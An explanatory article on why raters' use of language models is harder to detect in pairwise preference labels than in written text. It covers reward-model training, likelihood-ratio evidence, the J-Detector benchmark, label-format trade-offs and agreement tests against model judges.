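# Why model use is harder to detect in pairwise preference labels than in written text

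## Preference labels, rater use of models, and the signs that checkers look for

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. Companies that build chatbots buy these labels because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can compare two answers and pick one. Training on the labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the raters, the people paid to choose, often work for an outside vendor. Some raters have a language model choose for them. A buyer who suspects this has little to examine, because a label may contain only "first" or "second", with none of the vocabulary, punctuation or style found in a machine-written essay.

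*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA collected a public set of more than 40,000 comparisons. Each rater saw a conversation and two replies from different language models, then picked a score from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, though a rater could declare neither reply valid. Raters explained each score in 10 to 50 words. Three to five raters judged every pair independently, and over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. The rules allowed raters to check facts with a search engine but prohibited them from using language models.

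Other buyers use different scales. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. Developers often discard the extra detail. In its early work, Anthropic collected eight levels of preference but reduced them to a binary choice before training.

### From labels to a training signal

A chatbot does not learn from the labels directly. Developers first train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The usual recipe, which Lambert sets out, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the probability that a rater prefers A is

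P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives it about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model to assign the highest possible probability to the raters' choices. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the chosen response. If the model already scores response A two points above response B, a rater who picks A adds a penalty of 0.13 and barely changes the scores, while a rater who picks B adds 2.13 and pulls the scores closer together. Over many labels, the score gap between two kinds of response settles near the value that matches how often raters chose each. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

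The formula does not account for who made the choice, so a label from an attentive specialist affects the scores as much as one from a chatbot in another browser tab.

### Full substitution, partial use and random clicking

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, distinguish study participants who use a language model for parts of a task from those who hand over the whole task, on a continuum with no clear cut-offs. The same distinction applies to preference labels. Under full substitution, a rater submits the model's choice on every pair. Partial use covers a rater who does this only on some pairs, perhaps the long or technical ones, and a rater who asks for the model's opinion and then decides. In the second case the rater makes the final choice, but it is unclear how much of the judgment is the rater's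 own. Random clicking involves no model, but it is included here because a checker can easily mistake it for model use.

These habits damage the reward model in different ways. Suppose that honest raters prefer a concise reply to a padded one in 60% of comparisons, and that some model judge, a language model asked to make the same comparison, always prefers the padded one. Now replace a fifth of the labels:

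| Source of the replaced fifth | Share of labels favouring the concise reply |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | 58% |
| Raters who pick whichever reply they think worse | 56% |
| The model judge | 48% |

Random clicks shrink the gap between the two scores, and even the saboteurs don't change which score is higher as long as they are a minority. The model's labels reverse the order because its errors all go in the same direction. The numbers are invented, but the pattern agrees with Lambert's rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while model-made data has low noise and high bias.

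Wang and colleagues note a well-documented bias in GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that many developers used as a labeller. It tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to respond similarly. They add that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict what a company may do commercially with GPT-4's labels. A buyer needs to know where the labels came from to comply with such terms.

Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the cost of a label from a frontier model at under a cent. When a rater submits a model's choice instead of their own, the buyer pays at least a hundred times what the label would have cost directly from the model. It is less certain that the resulting chatbot is worse. According to Lambert, academic studies find that model-made preference data performs about as well as human data, while the leading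 companies still treat human data as a competitive advantage. The model's choice may well be better on some pairs, but the buyer can no longer decide which pairs go to people and which to a model.

Ordinary quality control catches random clicking far better than model use. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed most closely, and they dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. Such a filter tends to remove a random clicker's labels, but it keeps those of a model-assisted rater who sides with the majority. Two raters who consult the same model will also tend to agree with each other, which can push an honest dissenter's label out of the data.

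### What checkers look for

The news site 404 Media has reported on how one large labelling operation polices model use. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) described the work of OpenAI's contractors, who read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and critique a set of responses. Eight days later, in September 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. The second report draws on internal documents and three anonymous contractors, one of whom said of model use that "people are let go for it all the time". It gives no count of dismissals, and OpenAI declined to comment.

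Some contractors review the work of others under instructions to watch for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI (such as too many em dashes) and people who finish very quickly. The guiding rule is "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." The instructions forbid GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, and all similar tools as unreliable. Reviewers must not tell suspected colleagues what gave them away, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

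That advice is sensible when there is a pattern to judge. OpenAI's contractors write summaries and critiques, so a reviewer can consider word choice, punctuation and speed together. The reviewers' accuracy is unknown. Mercor, which hired two of Cox's sources, told 404 Media that it removes an expert once it has confirmed AI use, but did not explain what counts as confirmation. One dismissed contractor did admit to using AI, saying they had "needed a little boost".

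Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies and who, without using a model, either chose responses at random or deliberately chose the worst. On pairs where one response is plainly better, a rater who chooses at random agrees with a capable model judge about half the time, and one who deliberately chooses the worst agrees less often, so a check for suspiciously close agreement with models would flag neither. A check for speed might flag them both, but wrongly as model users.

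Academic researchers rely on much the same clues. Their worry dates from the first year of ChatGPT, when *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated from writing style and keystroke logs that 33–46% of crowd workers had used a language model on a summarisation task. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, about collecting free-text answers from online workers. Of the 100 who had done such work, 44 had seen what they took to be model use. When asked how they knew, 28 of the 44 (63.6%) cited an AI-like writing style, and the same number cited unusually fast completion.

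The survey recorded the signs researchers rely on to detect model use, but it could not measure how often those researchers were right. It covered only free-text tasks, and preference labelling need not involve free text.

### False positives, F1 and AUC

One measure of how good a sign is is its false positive rate, the share of honest raters wrongly flagged as model-assisted. Prolific, which recruits paid participants for online studies, reports in *Introducing authenticity checks* that its check on written answers has a false positive rate of 0.6%. That would mean about six in every thousand honest people are wrongly flagged.

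Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be a badly misleading measure. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy with 250 paid participants and logged what each did in the browser. Of the 199 whose pages allowed pasting, they treated 46 as suspected model users because of how they copied and pasted or because they admitted it. Xu and Malkin then tried a simpler sign, frequent switching to another browser tab, which matched their own classification 79.9% of the time. A test that flagged nobody would have matched it 77% of the time, since 153 of the 199 were not under suspicion.

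F1 exposes the problem. It combines precision, the share of flagged people who really did use a model, with recall, the share of model users whom the test flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and gives no credit for correctly leaving people unflagged, so a test that flags nobody scores 0. Tab switching scored 0.545. Combined with the accuracy, this score implies that tab switching flagged 24 of the 46 suspects (a recall of 52%) and 18 people who were not suspects (a precision of 57%). These figures measure agreement with another set of suspicions, because Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used a model.

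Unlike F1, AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the threshold the checker sets for calling a rater suspicious. It is the chance that a randomly chosen model-assisted rater gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect test yields 1. If three model-assisted raters score 90, 80 and 70 and two honest raters score 75 and 60, the model-assisted rater scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. AUC measures how well a test ranks raters, but a buyer cannot tell from it how many honest raters will score above a particular threshold.

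### The same signs when only a choice is recorded

Most of the signs in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues need prose to work on.

| Sign | Share of the 44 researchers citing it | What remains of it in a bare choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI-like writing style | 63.6% | Nothing |
| Unusually fast completion | 63.6% | The time spent on each pair |
| Overly fluent or generic answers | 43.2% | Nothing |
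| High similarity across workers | 31.8% | Agreement between raters, which honest work also produces |
| Markup formatting | 31.8% | Nothing |
| Close resemblance to known model output | 29.5% | Agreement with a model judge's choices |
| Voluntary disclosure | 20.5% | All of it |
| Automated detection tools | 11.4% | Nothing to run them on |

When the buyer also asks for a written reason, checkers can look for the signs of model use found in text, but these signs are weaker because ten to fifty words is a small sample. In *What are authenticity checks?*, Prolific advises against using its language-model check when answers are very short or a study has no free text. A rater may also take the choice from a model and explain it in their own words, or make the choice themselves and have a model tidy the explanation, which is probably tempting for someone working in a second language. AI-like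 prose in the reason is therefore only limited evidence that a model chose the label.

Similarity between workers is much weaker evidence of model use in preference labels than in written text. Two people who separately submit the same unusual paragraph look suspicious, but two raters who pick the same response don't, since they would agree half the time by choosing at random and buyers hope for considerably more agreement than that. Each matching choice is very weak evidence, so a checker has to add up a great many of them. The same is true of resemblance to known model output, which a checker measures in labels by counting how often the rater agrees with a model judge.

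Checkers can use speed as a sign in preference labels just as they can in written text, because measuring it doesn't require any text. But fast work can indicate low effort of any kind, and the suspected model users in Xu and Malkin's survey were, if anything, slower than the other respondents.

Browser records are probably less useful for detecting model use in preference labels than in written text. Xu and Malkin's main rule required a participant to copy at least ten words of the survey and also paste in at least ten words from elsewhere. They required both because 30.7% of all responses contained at least one copy or paste, so either alone was weak evidence. A rater who consults a chatbot about a pair may copy the prompt and the two responses, but doesn't need to paste anything back, because the rater enters the decision with a click. A rater who uses a screenshot doesn't need to copy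 any text either. Tab switching can still be recorded, but it is probably a worse sign for preference labels than it was in the drone survey, because projects such as NVIDIA's encourage raters to look facts up. The number of mouse clicks was not useful even when participants wrote text, averaging 71.8 for suspects and 69.1 for everyone else.

Prolific sells a second check that looks for bots and covers every type of question, including multiple choice. It looks for scripted or non-human behaviour on the page, so it is aimed at software agents that operate the browser entirely in place of a person. A person who reads a chatbot's verdict and then clicks the button still shows human behaviour on the page.

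Asking raters whether they used a model works as well for preference labels as for written text, if raters answer honestly. In Xu and Malkin's survey, no Prolific participant admitted to using a model, although the copy-and-paste rules had flagged 8% of those who took the basic version. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, 38.8% admitted it, but Xu and Malkin suspect that some of them were ticking boxes without reading.

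The multiple-choice part of the same survey is the closest parallel to auditing preference labels. Suspected model users differed significantly from the others on six of nine opinion questions. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. These differences could reflect a model's preferences. But only 67.4% of the suspected users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the rest, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when Xu and Malkin tested them. Perhaps many of the suspected users wrote their text answers with a model and then clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them. Xu and Malkin could not determine which explanation was correct.

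## How much evidence a choice carries and how the label format changes it

Writing a paragraph of a hundred words involves about a hundred choices, and each may lean slightly towards the wording a language model would have used. A binary preference label records one choice between two options, so it holds at most one bit of information, and on many pairs an honest rater and a language model would choose the same option. An auditor therefore has to pool labels, and the number needed depends on how differently people and models choose and on what the buyer asked raters to record.

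### The likelihood ratio and the number of labels needed

The standard measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed labels are if the rater used a model than if not. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 points towards an honest rater. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains why no test of written text can beat one that uses this ratio. When human and machine texts are equally common, a detector that knows exactly how probable every text is from each source does best by naming the source that makes the text more probable. It will still make mistakes on texts that both could have produced, and a better algorithm cannot remove those mistakes because the text doesn't contain the information needed to correct them.

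Evidence builds up quickly in a paragraph. Suppose each word, given the words before it, is on average 7% more probable from a model than from a person. The ratios for successive words multiply, so after 100 words the likelihood ratio is 1.07^100, or about 870.

Labels are slower. Suppose the auditor has asked a model judge about every pair, and that honest raters choose the same response as the judge on 70% of pairs (this share is the agreement rate). Under full substitution the rate rises to 90%. It would probably not reach 100%, since the rater may use a different model or prompt from the auditor's. Each label then multiplies the likelihood ratio by one of two numbers:

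- a match: 0.90 / 0.70 ≈ 1.29
- a mismatch: 0.10 / 0.30 ≈ 0.33

One match is almost worthless. If half the raters used models, the best possible test on a single label would still be wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes it easier to see how labels accumulate. A match adds 0.251 and a mismatch subtracts 1.099, so a rater who submits the model's choice on every pair gains on average

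0.9 × 0.251 − 0.1 × 1.099 ≈ 0.116 per label

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 has a logarithm of 6.91, and 6.91 / 0.116 is about 60 labels.

Results vary widely around that average by chance. A rater with 54 matches in 60 has a ratio of about 1,070, while one with 53 has a ratio of only about 280. Roughly four in ten raters who used a model on every pair would be below 1,000 after 60 labels. A threshold of 1,000 is reasonable when few raters use a model. If only one in a hundred does, the odds start at 99 to 1 against model use, and a ratio of 1,000 brings them to about 10 to 1 in favour.

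Partial use is much harder to detect. A rater who submits the model's choice on half the pairs and chooses honestly on the rest would match the judge on 80% of them. A match now multiplies the ratio by 1.14 and a mismatch by 0.67, so the average gain falls to 0.026 per label and reaching a ratio of 1,000 takes about 270 labels. Halving the gap in agreement more than quadruples the number of labels needed. This is close to a general rule for written text, derived by Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), that the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between the two sources.

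The figure of 270 also assumes that the auditor is testing for partial use. If the auditor tests for full substitution, the same rater's log-likelihood ratio falls by an average of 0.019 per label, because the mismatches on the honest half lower it more than the matches raise it. After 270 labels, the likelihood ratio would typically be about 1 to 150, which is fairly strong evidence for the wrong conclusion that the rater didn't use a model, and collecting more labels would strengthen that evidence.

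These numbers are all invented, and the calculation treats each label as independent evidence. It also assumes that every honest rater agrees with the judge on 70% of pairs, but honest raters vary. An honest rater who agreed with the judge on 85% of pairs would reach a ratio of 1,000 after about 140 labels without using a model. Some pairs provide far more evidence than others, especially disputed pairs, on which model judges favour one response and most verified human raters favour the other.

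### J-Detector

*Who's Your Judge?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiment on detecting model use from labels alone, a task it calls judgment detection. The detector receives a group of judgments, each containing the judged material and its score but no written feedback. It must decide whether a person or a language model produced the group. The definition covers ratings of a single response, choices between two and rankings of several.

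The label "first" alone gives no evidence of whether a person or a model made the choice. If the first response was much longer, more heavily formatted and more confident in tone, the label gives some evidence, because model judges tend to favour such responses. J-Detector, built by Li and colleagues, tries to capture this link by describing each judgment with three sets of features.

The first set is the recorded scores. The second describes the responses' language: length, vocabulary variety, readability, sentence complexity, and the frequency of hedges such as "possibly" and connectives such as "however". For a pair, J-Detector also uses the difference between the two responses on each measure. The third set comes from a small language model, Qwen3-8B, which judges the same material. For a pair, it compares the responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity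 and gives its own score from −3 to 3. The reasoning is that model judges share biases, so one model's scores help predict another's. J-Detector therefore partly tests whether the recorded scores agree with those of a small model.

J-Detector uses a classifier made of many decision trees, which learns which combinations of features suggest a model's judgment by training on judgments of known origin. The classifier gives each judgment a score, in principle the logarithm of the odds that a model produced it, and J-Detector adds up the scores over the group. If the scores are accurate and the training data contained equal shares of human and model judgments, this is the same sum as in the 60-label calculation, except that the classifier has learned how much each label should count.

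To train and test it, Li and colleagues assembled JD-Bench, which combines human judgments from four public datasets with judgments from 20 language models. HelpSteer2 contains ratings of single responses, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer3, from NVIDIA, contains pairwise comparisons on the scale from −3 to 3 and is the closest of the four to ordinary preference labelling. The other two are peer reviews from NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and ANTIQUE, a set of relevance rankings for answers to open-ended questions. Each dataset supplied more than 60,000 training examples, and a buyer is likely to have far fewer whose source is certain.

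### The detectability index

Li and colleagues also offer a formula for how easy a group of judgments, G, should be to detect:

Det(G) = 1 − exp(−β m d log S Δ²)

The result runs from 0, when people and models are indistinguishable, towards 1, when detection is certain. The terms are:

- m, the number of judgments in the group.
- d, the number of qualities scored in each judgment, which is five for HelpSteer2 and one for HelpSteer3.
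- log S, the natural logarithm of the number of options on the scale. It is 0.69 for a binary choice and 1.95 for a seven-point scale.
- Δ, the total variation distance between human and model judgments. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of outcomes. Identical sources have a distance of 0, and sources that never give the same judgment have a distance of 1. In the example with agreement rates of 70% and 90% it is 0.2.
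- β, a positive constant that depends on the dataset and the model.

Because Δ is squared, it takes four times as many labels to reach the same index when a model's judgments are half as far from human ones. Each added label in a group also raises the index less than the one before, because of the exponential.

The index takes its form from the theory that Chakraborty and colleagues applied to text. They considered an auditor who has many posts from one social media account and wants to know whether a machine wrote them. Even if human and machine posts are nearly indistinguishable individually, the errors of the best test shrink exponentially as the number of posts grows, provided the posts are independent samples from the same source. The index replaces the number of samples with m × d × log S, so in effect it treats extra qualities and a finer scale as more independent samples.

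Labels usually aren't independent of each other. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had NVIDIA's raters score two responses on five qualities and then say which they preferred. The overall preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, so the helpfulness scores already predict most of the preference. Labels from one rater overlap in a similar way. A rater with a strong taste for long answers will show it on every pair, and a test that adds up the labels will count that taste each time.

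Another problem is that the log S term raises the index whenever a scale gains points, even though extra points are evidence only if people and models use them differently. The index is a reasonable guide to which changes should help, but a poor way to calculate how many labels an audit needs.

### Results by format

The table shows how the random-forest version of J-Detector performed on groups of four judgments. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

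| Dataset | What the rater records | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Five scores for one response | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| NeurIPS reviews | Five scores for one paper | 1.00 | 0.970 |
| ANTIQUE | A ranking of three answers | 0.91 | 0.826 |
| HelpSteer3 | One comparative score for a pair | 0.77 | 0.740 |

Four five-part ratings were enough for almost perfect detection, while four pairwise labels gave a ranking that was better than chance but far too unreliable to justify accusing anyone. The responses were hardly needed on HelpSteer2, where RoBERTa, a small text classifier, also reached an AUC of 1.00 from the scores alone. People and models evidently fill in the five scores in different patterns. A single comparative score has no such pattern, and RoBERTa reached only 0.65 on HelpSteer3. Adding the two responses to its input did not help.

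Using a language model as the detector worked no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50 on all four datasets. It isn't clear what this implies for agreement tests, because the main text of *Who's Your Judge?* describes the simplest of these baselines as comparing the labels with a model's own scores, while the appendix describes a prompt that asks the model to guess the source.

Detection improves with more labels. On HelpSteer3, F1 rose from 0.639 for one label to 0.850 for groups of sixteen. If half the groups came from models, as the results of the guessing baselines suggest, a test that flagged every group would score 0.667, which is higher than the single-label result.

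Li and colleagues also changed the format within a dataset, which is a fairer test than comparing datasets. When they reduced HelpSteer3's scale to the direction of the preference, without its strength, F1 fell from 0.729 to 0.577. When they kept only one of the five scores in the NeurIPS reviews, it fell from 0.972 to 0.723. Both changes go in the direction the index predicts, but the index predicts the size of format effects less well. By the index, with β and Δ held equal, four HelpSteer2 ratings are equivalent to about sixteen HelpSteer3 labels, but four HelpSteer2 ratings reached 0.995 and sixteen HelpSteer3 labels reached only 0.850. Presumably people and models differ more in how they fill in five scores than in which response they prefer.

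Detection is harder when raters use different models. Li and colleagues mixed judgments from two, three, five or ten randomly chosen models into the training and test data, and F1 on HelpSteer2 fell from 0.998 to 0.669, about what a detector would score by flagging everything. The near-perfect results on five-part ratings therefore seem to depend on training and testing the detector on the same single model, whereas a real pool of raters may use half a dozen. The drop was relatively small for the NeurIPS reviews, perhaps because models share more of their biases when they judge papers.

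Judgments from better models are harder to detect. Models that scored higher on LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between replies from different models, produced judgments that were harder to distinguish from human ones using J-Detector. Larger models were less detectable than smaller ones from the same family, and models built for reasoning or judging were less detectable than ordinary ones. The models in JD-Bench, such as GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025 or earlier, so a rater who consults a current model in late 2026 is probably harder to catch than one who used any of these.

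### What the benchmark does not test

Every group in JD-Bench comes wholly from a person or wholly from a model, so the benchmark tests full substitution but not partial use. The 270-label calculation suggests that partial use would be much harder to detect. J-Detector adds up its evidence in the same way, so a rater's honest labels would offset the model's.

The benchmark also assumes that the public labels described as human came from people. This is a safe assumption for ANTIQUE, which appeared in 2020, before ChatGPT. NVIDIA prohibited its HelpSteer3 raters from using language models, but that doesn't guarantee they complied. If some didn't, J-Detector was trained on model judgments marked as human and was scored as wrong when it detected them, so its true accuracy could be higher than reported.

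A published human label can combine several people's choices. The overall preference that Wang and colleagues published for each HelpSteer3 pair is the rounded average of the three labels that their filter kept. Averaging smooths out individual quirks, so a detector trained on these labels learns to distinguish a model from a small group of annotators, which may be easier or harder than distinguishing it from one person.

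Some of J-Detector's cues may not be specific to models. One is length, and people also tend to prefer longer text. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to judge legal work that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers preferred the version with the higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons. Those versions were usually longer, so the researchers ran 300 further comparisons with the lengths reversed. They estimated that length accounted for about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. This isn't necessarily a bias, since thorough legal work tends to be long, but a lawyer who reliably prefers longer memos would leave much the same pattern in the labels as a model with that preference.

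### Choosing a label format

A buyer can make model use easier to detect by asking for a finer scale, scores for several qualities or a short written reason, rather than only a binary choice.

The finer scale adds the least work, because raters have to read both responses anyway and choosing "slightly better" over "better" takes little extra time. The strength of a preference may also reveal something that its direction does not. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) compared labels from graduate students with labels from language models and found a moderate correlation on which response was better but low agreement on how much better it was. Recording strength may also improve the reward model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues gave strong preferences more weight in training, and the score on RewardBench, a standard test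 of reward models, rose from 91.5 to 92.7. Another method of using preference strength brought no gain.

Ratings of preference strength are noisy. The HelpSteer2 raters' raw scores had a weighted kappa of 0.489, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Removing outlying scores and unclear pairs raised it to 0.878. Weak preferences are particularly unstable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which people judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same side in 58.6% of cases they had first marked "slightly better", compared with 73.9% for "much better".

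Honest raters also learn scoring habits from whoever trains them. In HelpSteer3, strong preferences were common in the three subsets that one vendor managed, while scores in another vendor's subset clustered around the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors' training may explain this, though the prompts differed too. An auditor who judges one vendor's raters against a standard based on the other vendor's raters could easily mistake these habits for model use. A rater can also evade the test by copying the model's choice of response and making up how strong the preference is.

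Even so, a buyer should probably collect the finer scale and store the individual scores. The buyer can still collapse them to binary labels before training, as Anthropic did in its early work, but can't recover the strength of a preference that a rater never recorded.

Scores for several qualities improved detection far more in JD-Bench, but they take much longer to collect. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two pieces of work and 4.73 minutes to score one piece against a list of criteria. Scoring both pieces would therefore take roughly five times as long as comparing them. Adding scores for one pair in ten would increase the total time by about half. The increase would probably be smaller for a chatbot project, because the five HelpSteer2 ratings are simpler than a legal scoring guide. For very short material, scoring may take hardly any longer than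 comparing. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in time between the two, but it had only eight participants, and a decision took them about ten seconds.

The evidence is mixed on whether separate scores are noisier than direct comparisons. Scores recovered the intended order of the legal work in 54.2% of cases, compared with 66.9% for direct comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), in which five experts judged paintings, likewise found better agreement between experts on comparisons than on ratings for nearly every combination of painting type and quality. Dsouza and Kovatchev, however, had 33 students label the same 720 conversations in both formats and found similar agreement between raters in each. The formats were still not interchangeable, because a student's separate ratings of two responses implied the same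 preference (or lack of one) as that student's direct comparison only 60% of the time.

A buyer who wants pairwise labels shouldn't replace them with ratings just for an audit. Adding ratings to a sample of pairs is more reasonable, but the longer, duller task gives raters more reason to open a chatbot. The auditor would also learn little from the sample about raters who use a model only on the other pairs.

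A written reason restores some of the evidence that a bare choice lacks, but NVIDIA limits reasons to 10 to 50 words, a length at which text detectors are weakest. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reports that a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of 200-token human passages (a token is a word or part of one) can have a very different false positive rate at 20 tokens. The rate is often far higher because scores for human text vary more in shorter passages. The paper proposes that detectors return "not enough text" in such cases. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the most common length was 14 words among machine texts that the detector missed and 34 words among human texts that it wrongly flagged. Both lengths fall within NVIDIA's range, though these counts don't give the error rate at either length.

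Newer detectors work better on short text. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports detectors for scientific writing that caught more than 88% of machine-written prose passages under 100 words, at a threshold that flagged one human-written passage in a thousand. An auditor can also pool the reasons written alongside labels, just as they can pool the labels. Sixty reasons come to between 600 and 3,000 words, which is plenty of text for a detector, provided the same source wrote all of it.

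Combining text and scores can also improve detection. In Li and colleagues' test on peer reviews with 60 training examples, a text detector reached 67.2, J-Detector reached 64.4, and the two combined reached 74.6. When they removed the text from 15% of the reviews, the combination reached 99.3, compared with 90.5 for text alone. Each review had five scores, so a pairwise label would probably add less.

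The more serious weakness of a written reason is that a model will supply one along with its choice. For three of the four datasets, including HelpSteer3, the prompts that Li and colleagues used to generate model labels also asked for a rationale. Requiring a reason therefore adds work on every pair for honest raters but almost none for raters who use a model. Xu and Malkin found that human readers were fairly good at spotting machine-written survey answers, but they attributed this mostly to how few people were trying to hide their use of a model.

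Honest raters who write in a second language face the opposite risk, that of being wrongly flagged. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors judged 91 essays by non-native English speakers, all written without AI, and wrongly flagged 61.3% of them on average. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the same essays, the figure dropped to 11.6%. Those detectors are old, and current ones may do better. A low detection rate helps raters who only use a model to tidy their English. *SnapJudge* detected just 24.9% of AI-edited passages in one test set and 1.9% in another where AI had polished a tenth of the sentences.

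## Comparing a rater's choices with those of known model judges

An auditor who has only the labels can ask known models to judge the same pairs and count how often the rater chose the same response. This test works on binary choices and needs no written text or detector trained on labels of known origin. The auditor also needs a baseline from honest raters, because they too agree with models on most pairs.

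### Running the reference models

The auditor first picks the reference models. Raters probably use whichever chatbots are cheap and familiar, so the reference set should include free or entry-level versions from the largest companies as well as their best models.

Each reference model should receive the same conversation, pair of responses and labelling instructions as the raters. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight frontier models the same materials and answer options as human annotators, using pairs of responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. A model-assisted rater may paste in only the two responses and ask something like "which is better?", so a second, inexpensive run with a short prompt is worthwhile.

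The auditor should also run each pair in both orders. When Ai and colleagues swapped the two replies, even the most stable of the eight models reversed about a quarter of its choices. Those pairs were unusually close, but order can affect a model's choices on other pairs too. A copied label depends on the order in which the rater pasted the replies, which was most likely the order on the screen, so the fairest comparison is with the model's choice in that order. Running the other order helps to identify pairs on which the model's choice is stable.

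A single run per order isn't enough either, because a model's verdict can change between runs. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, asked six models to judge the same pairs twice under identical conditions. The most consistent model repeated its verdict 97% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 81% of the time. A rater who copied Haiku on every pair would therefore match an auditor's single run of Haiku on only about 81% of pairs. Using Haiku's most frequent choice over many runs would raise the match rate to 89% at best. The auditor can also use the extra runs to find pairs to leave out, since the models changed their verdicts most often when the two answers were close in quality.

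### Agreement rate and kappa

A high agreement rate can be misleading. Suppose that 100 pairs each contain one reply from a new chatbot and one from an old chatbot, and that a rater and a model judge chose as follows:

| | Judge prefers new | Judge prefers old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater prefers new | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Rater prefers old | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The rater and the judge agree on 60 + 20 = 80 pairs, an agreement rate of 80%. But both usually prefer the new chatbot, so they would often agree even if their choices on individual pairs were unrelated. The expected agreement by chance is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover:

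kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

If both had preferred each chatbot half the time, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) notes that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one system wins most of the comparisons. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), for example, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with a majority of experts at almost the same rate, 75.3% and 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. These figures imply chance agreement of about 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini.

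Kappa helps distinguish copying from careless clicking. If the auditor records labels by position, a rater who always picks the first reply has a kappa of exactly 0 with any judge, however many of their choices match.

Kappa doesn't distinguish copying from good judgment. Two people who both notice a factual error will choose the same reply, and kappa counts this as agreement beyond chance, so no value of kappa proves model use. The auditor has to compare the rater's kappa with that of verified human raters on the same pairs.

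### How often people and models agree

Several recent projects have measured agreement on preference data, but few measured all three kinds together. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closest. In it, 21 models judged 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets, and seven people judged 23 cases, nearly all chosen because models had disagreed on them. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' choices on 500 pairs of data analyses with the votes of the people who had submitted the tasks. Smaller comparisons cover dementia-care dialogues (*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, 2026), persuasive arguments (*STATe-of-Thoughts*, 2026) and emotional support (*MindTailor*, 2026).

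| Source | Human–human | Human–model | Model–model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 62.1% (23 chosen cases) | 66.5% (reference labels) | 74.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | – | 66.2–67.2% | – |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56.0% | 72.0% (human majority) | – |
| *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* | – | 73.9–75.3% (expert majority, two best models) | – |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | – | 81.3% (human majority) | – |
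| *MindTailor* | – | – | 66–76%, or 82–91% without ties |
| Casu and colleagues, weighted kappa | 0.34 | 0.21–0.32 | – |

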